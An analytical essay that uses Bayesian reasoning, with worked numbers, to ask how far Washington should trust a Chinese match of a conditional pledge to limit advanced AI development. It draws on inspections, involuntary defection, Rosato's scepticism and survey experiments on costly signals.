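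Suppose the pledge is deep and inspectors monitor it, so that 70 per cent of sincere governments would match it but only 15 per cent of insincere ones. The likelihood ratio is about 4.7, so a match raises the odds that Beijing is sincere from 0.43 to 2, and the official's belief rises to about 0.67. A match is unlikely, though, because only 315 of the 1,000 governments would match.

In the worked example with payoffs, a deep pledge with strong monitoring perfectly separated sincere governments from insincere ones. Real officials don't know what the limit costs Beijing or what a breakout is worth to it, so they should expect some insincere governments to match and some sincere ones to refuse. Their guess about the insincere governments matters most. If 30 per cent of those would match instead of 15, the belief that Beijing is sincere rises only to 0.50 instead of 0.67. Raising the share of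 sincere governments that match from 70 to 90 per cent has a smaller effect, moving the belief from 0.67 to 0.72.

### What a sceptic and an optimist should conclude

Officials disagree about China before any pledge arrives. The table applies the same likelihood ratios to three starting beliefs.

| Belief before | Cheap pledge: Beijing matches | Cheap pledge: Beijing refuses | Deep, monitored pledge: Beijing matches | Deep, monitored pledge: Beijing refuses |
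|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Middle, 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Optimist, 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

A match that requires little of Beijing shouldn't change anybody's mind. After a deep match, the sceptic should be more than three times as confident that Beijing is sincere, but should still think it probably isn't. Raising that confidence to about 0.71 would take a second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first.

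Some people say that nothing Beijing did would persuade them. They may have a very low prior. Someone who began at 0.01 would be at about 0.05 after the deep match, and would need four such pieces of evidence to get past 0.6. Or they may believe that an insincere government would copy anything a sincere one did, however much it had to give up, which is a claim about the likelihood ratio. It helps to know which they mean, because an argument about China's record bears mostly on the prior, while an argument about how much the limit makes Beijing give up bears on the likelihood ratio.

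### Why cheap matches don't add up

One easy match should raise an observer's belief that Beijing is sincere only a little, but a dozen could seem to justify a large increase. Multiplying the odds by 1.12 twelve times raises the belief from 0.30 to 0.62. An official who did this after a few years of friendly announcements would end up almost as confident as one who had seen Beijing accept a deep, monitored limit.

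The multiplication is right only if each match is separate evidence, and these aren't. An insincere government that matches one undemanding pledge to keep American companies waiting, or to protect a trade truce, has the same reason to match the next. Suppose the 15 per cent of insincere governments that refuse the first pledge do so because they won't accept even a cosmetic limit, and the 5 per cent of sincere governments that refuse it would also refuse every later one. Then every government that matches the first pledge will match the other eleven, so the first match raises the belief to 0.32 and the rest don't change it.

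A second match should move an observer's belief only to the extent that a sincere government that matched the first pledge is more likely to match again than an insincere one that did. For the statements on AI that Washington and Beijing have made since 2024, a sincere government is probably very little more likely to do so. Each statement required almost nothing, and the same wish for calm relations could explain them all. Yoder's point that rising states cooperate while they are weak, whatever their aims, gives a broader explanation for all of them.

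An observer can't learn much from cooperation on other subjects either. Kydd suggested that two countries might start with a trade treaty and, once reassured, move on to a security treaty. Yoder objects that a state's goals can be compatible with its rival's on one subject and not on another. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain repeatedly over the Western Hemisphere, which mattered far more to Washington than to London. Once those disputes had gone Washington's way, the two countries' broader goals turned out to be largely compatible, so a British official who judged America by the quarrels would have been wrong. By the same reasoning, Chinese pressure in the South China Sea and a tariff deal are both weak evidence of whether Beijing would keep to an AI limit.

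Beijing's unwillingness to pay is also easy to misread as insincerity. Yoder notes that a rising state may withhold support from an arrangement it likes because a stronger state is already paying for it. A sincere China might let the Americans fund the inspectors for as long as they were willing.

### What Beijing does after it matches

China's conduct after the match is separate evidence when it tests something the match didn't. For example, the official who put the probability of sincerity at 0.67 after a deep match might then see inspectors find nothing wrong for a year.

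How much a year without violations should raise an observer's belief that Beijing is sincere depends on how good the inspectors are. If they have a 60 per cent chance of catching a secret programme within the year and would wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest governments, an honest government has a clean year 95 per cent of the time and a cheating one 40 per cent of the time. A clean year should then raise the belief from 0.67 to 0.83. If the inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance of catching a hidden programme, a clean year would raise it only to 0.68, because they would probably find no violations whether or not a programme existed.

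Clean inspections don't expose an insincere government that is complying while it waits for a better time to leave, though. If half of the insincere governments were waiting, the clean year with good inspectors would raise the belief to 0.74 instead of 0.83. Continued compliance is evidence against waiting only if the limit is holding Chinese companies back and Beijing has had a tempting chance to leave.

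Accepting inspections is stronger evidence of sincerity when the inspections are intrusive. An insincere government with a secret site elsewhere can safely welcome foreigners to a declared data centre, but it takes a bigger risk if it lets them pick an undeclared building at two days' notice. Suppose that, among governments that had matched, 80 per cent of the sincere ones and 40 per cent of the insincere ones would agree to this. Some sincere governments would refuse because they had military secrets to protect. Agreement would then raise the observer's belief that Beijing is sincere from 0.67 to 0.80.

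Punishing a violator can be even stronger evidence of sincerity, particularly if Beijing needs the company and Washington hadn't yet complained. If half of sincere governments and a fifth of insincere ones would publicly penalise a leading developer, the official's belief that Beijing is sincere rises from 0.67 to 0.83. But the official shouldn't multiply this likelihood ratio of 2.5 by the ratio for inspections, because a government with a well-hidden military programme might both punish a commercial company and open commercial buildings to draw attention away from the programme.

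All this evidence is more useful early because, as Yoder points out, the stronger state needs to learn a rising rival's intentions while it still has the advantage and can act on what it learns. Washington would rather discover bad intentions in month three, when American companies are well ahead, than in month thirty.

### Why a breach need not prove bad faith

Leaders sometimes make promises abroad that they later find they can't keep at home. The American political scientist Robert Putnam called this "involuntary defection" in a 1988 article on diplomacy and domestic politics. He described negotiators as playing two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home whose consent they need. Unlike a negotiator who breaks a promise because it is advantageous to do so, one who defects involuntarily meant to keep it but couldn't, typically because the legislature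 refused to ratify the deal. President Bill Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later. That rejection doesn't show that he signed in bad faith.

Beijing depends on companies, provincial governments and the army to carry out its promises, even though it has no Senate to win over. A provincial official who has borrowed heavily to build a data centre might let a company keep training. A company might split one large run into several and convince itself that the rule allowed it. Some of China's hackers in 2015 were contractors and criminals, and they may be a real example of this problem.

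A breach should still lower an observer's belief that Beijing is sincere. Suppose that in the first year one sincere government in ten has an unintended breach, and that inspectors find a breach by half of the insincere ones. An official who put the probability of sincerity at 0.67 should then lower it to 0.29. Beijing's response should move the belief again. Suppose that after a breach 70 per cent of sincere governments would stop the run, explain what happened and let inspectors in, compared with 20 per cent of insincere ones. If Beijing does this, the probability rises to 0.58. If it denies everything and refuses inspectors, the probability falls to 0.13.

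An insincere government can claim that a breach was involuntary. That claim is more believable about a small cloud company in the interior than about a famous developer that the regulator already licenses or a laboratory that belongs to the army. The excuse also becomes less useful with repetition, because a government that keeps failing to control its companies is a poor partner even if it means well. American companies that are holding back may be no better off with a sincere Beijing that can't enforce the limit than with an insincere one.

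Beijing would have to make the same allowances for Washington. An American company could sue to overturn the limit, or Congress could refuse to fund its enforcement, even if the president sincerely wanted to keep it. Chinese officials might doubt that the president was really unable to prevent this.

### Whether anyone can know a great power's intentions

Some scholars think it is hopeless to try to judge a state's sincerity this way. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, made the case in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" and summarized it in a policy brief, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Rosato defines intentions as a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. He argues that only a handful of people know these plans and that they can lie about them, even in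 a democracy.

Rosato then rejects each of the indirect clues. A state's goals are hard to identify, since historians with access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even a state that only wants security may try to get it by destroying a rival. Shared ideology didn't stop Germany from fighting four other liberal powers in the First World War. Arms cuts could be revealing, but great powers rarely make meaningful ones because cuts would leave them more vulnerable. International institutions such as the League of Nations didn't require members to give up force or allow for penalties for breaking the rules, so joining one showed little. Past behaviour is a guide only if the leader, the leader's goals and the circumstances at home and abroad all stay the same.

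Peaceful states also have a reason to hide their plans or look fierce, to deter anyone who might attack them. Even if Beijing would gladly keep an AI limit, it might refuse one in public to avoid looking weak. This is another reason to treat the fall to 0.13 with caution.

In a 2021 book, Rosato argues that great powers kept mistrusting each other even in supposed cases of mutual trust, including the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. His argument is hard to reconcile with the officials who changed their minds about Gorbachev, though it fits those who took years to do so.

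Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published it. Yoder and Haynes call Glaser and Kydd optimists. The optimists argue that some acts would set back a hostile state more than a peaceful one, and that a rational observer can't ignore such acts. They add that an uncertain state may run a smaller risk by trying cooperation than by starting a spiral of hostility with a rival that might have been peaceful. Yoder and Haynes think this argument is devastating to the sceptics' position as a theory of rational states, but that the position might survive as a description of how real people behave.

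In terms of Bayes' rule, Rosato argues that every likelihood ratio is close to 1. That seems too strong for a deep AI limit with inspectors and penalties, which would have the features that Rosato says the old institutions lacked. The AI question is also narrower than Rosato's, because an official needs to know only whether Beijing would keep one limit, not whether it plans a war in Asia in 2040. A plan to cheat on training runs needs engineers, chips and electricity, so it can't stay in the heads of a few leaders the way a war plan can.

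But Rosato claims that states can't be *confident*, and a belief of 0.67 isn't confidence. An official could accept most of the argument and still move from 0.30 to 0.67. The argument is strongest when applied to a government that matches the pledge while it waits. Such a government needs no secret site or engineers, only an intention to reconsider later, which it may not have formed yet.

### Intentions that change once power does

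The arithmetic so far has treated Beijing's type as fixed. Patell and Guest warn that it may change, which they call the type shift problem. This problem is more serious for advanced AI than for most technologies, because AI might give a government more power than any of its officials has ever had. Rivals who believe that absolute power corrupts may assume that the government's preferences will turn aggressive as it nears dominance.

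Xi might sincerely match a pledge in 2027 because he fears losing control of AI. Two years later, if Chinese models had caught up with American ones and the tools for controlling them had improved, he might see AI as more of an opportunity than a danger, or he might no longer be in charge.

Suppose a sincere government has a one in ten chance each year of turning insincere, and ignore changes in the other direction. A belief of 0.67 that Beijing is sincere then falls to 0.60 after a year and 0.54 after two, even if Beijing does nothing wrong. So a match from three years ago should count for less than one from last month. If governments are more likely to turn insincere as they gain power, the belief should fall fastest while Chinese companies are catching up.

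Patell and Guest think that continuing diplomacy can help a little because it provides newer evidence. A government could also appoint people with a record of restraint to the relevant posts, but an observer may doubt that they would show the same restraint with far more power. Measures that would bind a successor, such as chips in a third country or locks built into hardware, are more reliable than anything that depends on who is in office. An American official who sees Beijing accept one of these measures learns something about the present leaders and has less reason to worry about the next ones.

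### How people read the same signal

Bayes' rule describes how observers ought to update their beliefs, but several experiments on how people actually respond to costly signals suggest that even a well-chosen Chinese concession may not settle the argument in Washington.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They tested whether a concession's effect depends on who observes it, contrary to what most models of signalling assume. Doves, who needed the least reassurance, were the most likely to take Iran's concessions as good news and revise their beliefs. Hawks tended to dismiss the concessions, so the two groups ended up further apart.

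Suppose two officials agreed on the likelihood ratio but began with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60 that Beijing is sincere. A deep match would raise these to 0.67 and 0.88, narrowing the gap from 0.30 to 0.21. If the more sceptical official instead discounted most of the evidence and used a ratio of 1.5, their probability would rise only to 0.39, and the gap would grow to 0.48.

Kertzer and colleagues explain the pattern as motivated scepticism, the habit of picking holes in evidence that one doesn't like. But some of it could be reasonable. A hawk may honestly believe that Iran, or China, stands to gain so much from a later breakout that half of all insincere governments would accept a deep limit. The ratio would then be 1.4, and a rise from 0.30 to 0.38 would be correct. One way to tell the difference is to ask officials, before Beijing answers, what share of insincere governments would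 match. An official who says only 15 per cent, and then says after Beijing matches that any of them would have, is dismissing the evidence.

Yoder and Haynes' laboratory game allows a closer comparison, because its players really did have types. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how sure they were. They trusted a cooperative partner more when cooperating had put more money at risk, as the theory predicts. The share of cooperative moves that came from trustworthy players also gives a rough estimate of real likelihood ratios. About half the players were trustworthy, so a share of just under 60 per cent in the first rounds with the least money at risk implies a ratio a little below 1.5, and a share of nearly 85 per cent in those with the most at risk implies a ratio of nearly 5.7. The illustrative ratios of 1.12 for a shallow pledge and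 4.7 for a deep one are roughly similar.

Governments also decide in groups. In another experiment, Kertzer and co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight, than individuals did, and changed them less when new information came in. The experiment was about threats, and groups might treat a reassuring signal differently. If they don't, National Security Council members who start out suspicious of Beijing would respond more slowly to such a signal as a group than they would on their own.

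Experimenters disagree about how credible a public promise to a rival is. Some find that the public hardly punishes broken assurances, but Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that the fear of public punishment can make assurances believable. They also cite work by Cebul and colleagues finding that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. None of this research used a Chinese public and a Chinese leader, so it is a weak basis for guessing how much Xi would suffer at home for breaking a promise to the United States. He probably wouldn't suffer much if he justified the break by accusing the Americans of cheating.

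### When to reciprocate

Whether the United States should act on a belief that Beijing is sincere depends on what it could gain or lose. Suppose that American companies holding back alongside a sincere China is worth 4 to the United States, that holding back while an insincere China breaks the limit is a loss of 6, and that making no bargain is worth 0. If p is the probability that Beijing is sincere, trusting it is worth 4p − 6(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.6. More generally, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

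An easy match raises the official's belief that Beijing is sincere only from 0.30 to 0.32, so the official should not trust Beijing. A deep, monitored match raises it to 0.67, slightly above the 0.60 needed to justify trust. An easy match would change the decision only for someone who began between 0.57 and 0.60, while a deep match would change it for anyone who began between 0.24 and 0.60. That wider range probably includes many of the people who would take part in the decision.

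Washington has to do this calculation before it makes the offer, because a conditional pledge commits the United States to act once Beijing accepts. A president who then called the acceptance unconvincing and refused to act would be breaking a promise. With a prior of 0.30, offering the shallow pledge would lose the United States 2.4 on average, because so many insincere governments would accept it. Offering the deep pledge would gain about 0.2, mostly because it would deter many of those governments from accepting.

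Two officials can be equally confident that China is sincere and still disagree about what to do. One who thinks that losing the AI lead to a cheating China would cost 16 rather than 6 needs a belief of 0.8 to act. Another who fears an uncontrolled race more than a Chinese lead may put the gain from mutual restraint at 12, and would act at 0.33. Many disagreements about whether Beijing is trustworthy may be about the size of these costs and gains.

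Monitoring lowers the bar by reducing the loss. Suppose the loss of 6 builds up evenly over a year, at 0.5 a month. If inspectors were sure to find a breach within four months, and American companies then resumed at once, the loss would be 2 and the bar would fall to 0.33. If they were sure to find it within two months, the loss would be 1 and the bar 0.20. With either bar, an official could sensibly accept a match from a government that was probably insincere.

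Real inspectors may miss a breach. If they have a 60 per cent chance of finding it after two months and otherwise miss it altogether, the average loss is 3 and the bar is 0.43. With a 10 per cent chance the bar is 0.58, barely lower than with no inspectors. Monitoring also lowers the payoff whether or not Beijing cheats. If it lowers it by 1, the bar with the better inspectors goes back up to 0.57. The loss may also build up unevenly, because a secret run that finishes in the first month could do most of the damage before anyone notices.

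Belief also stays above the lower bar for longer as it fades to reflect the chance that Beijing may have changed its mind. If belief falls by a tenth of its value each year from 0.67, it drops below 0.6 soon after the first anniversary of the match, but stays above 0.43 for a little over four years.
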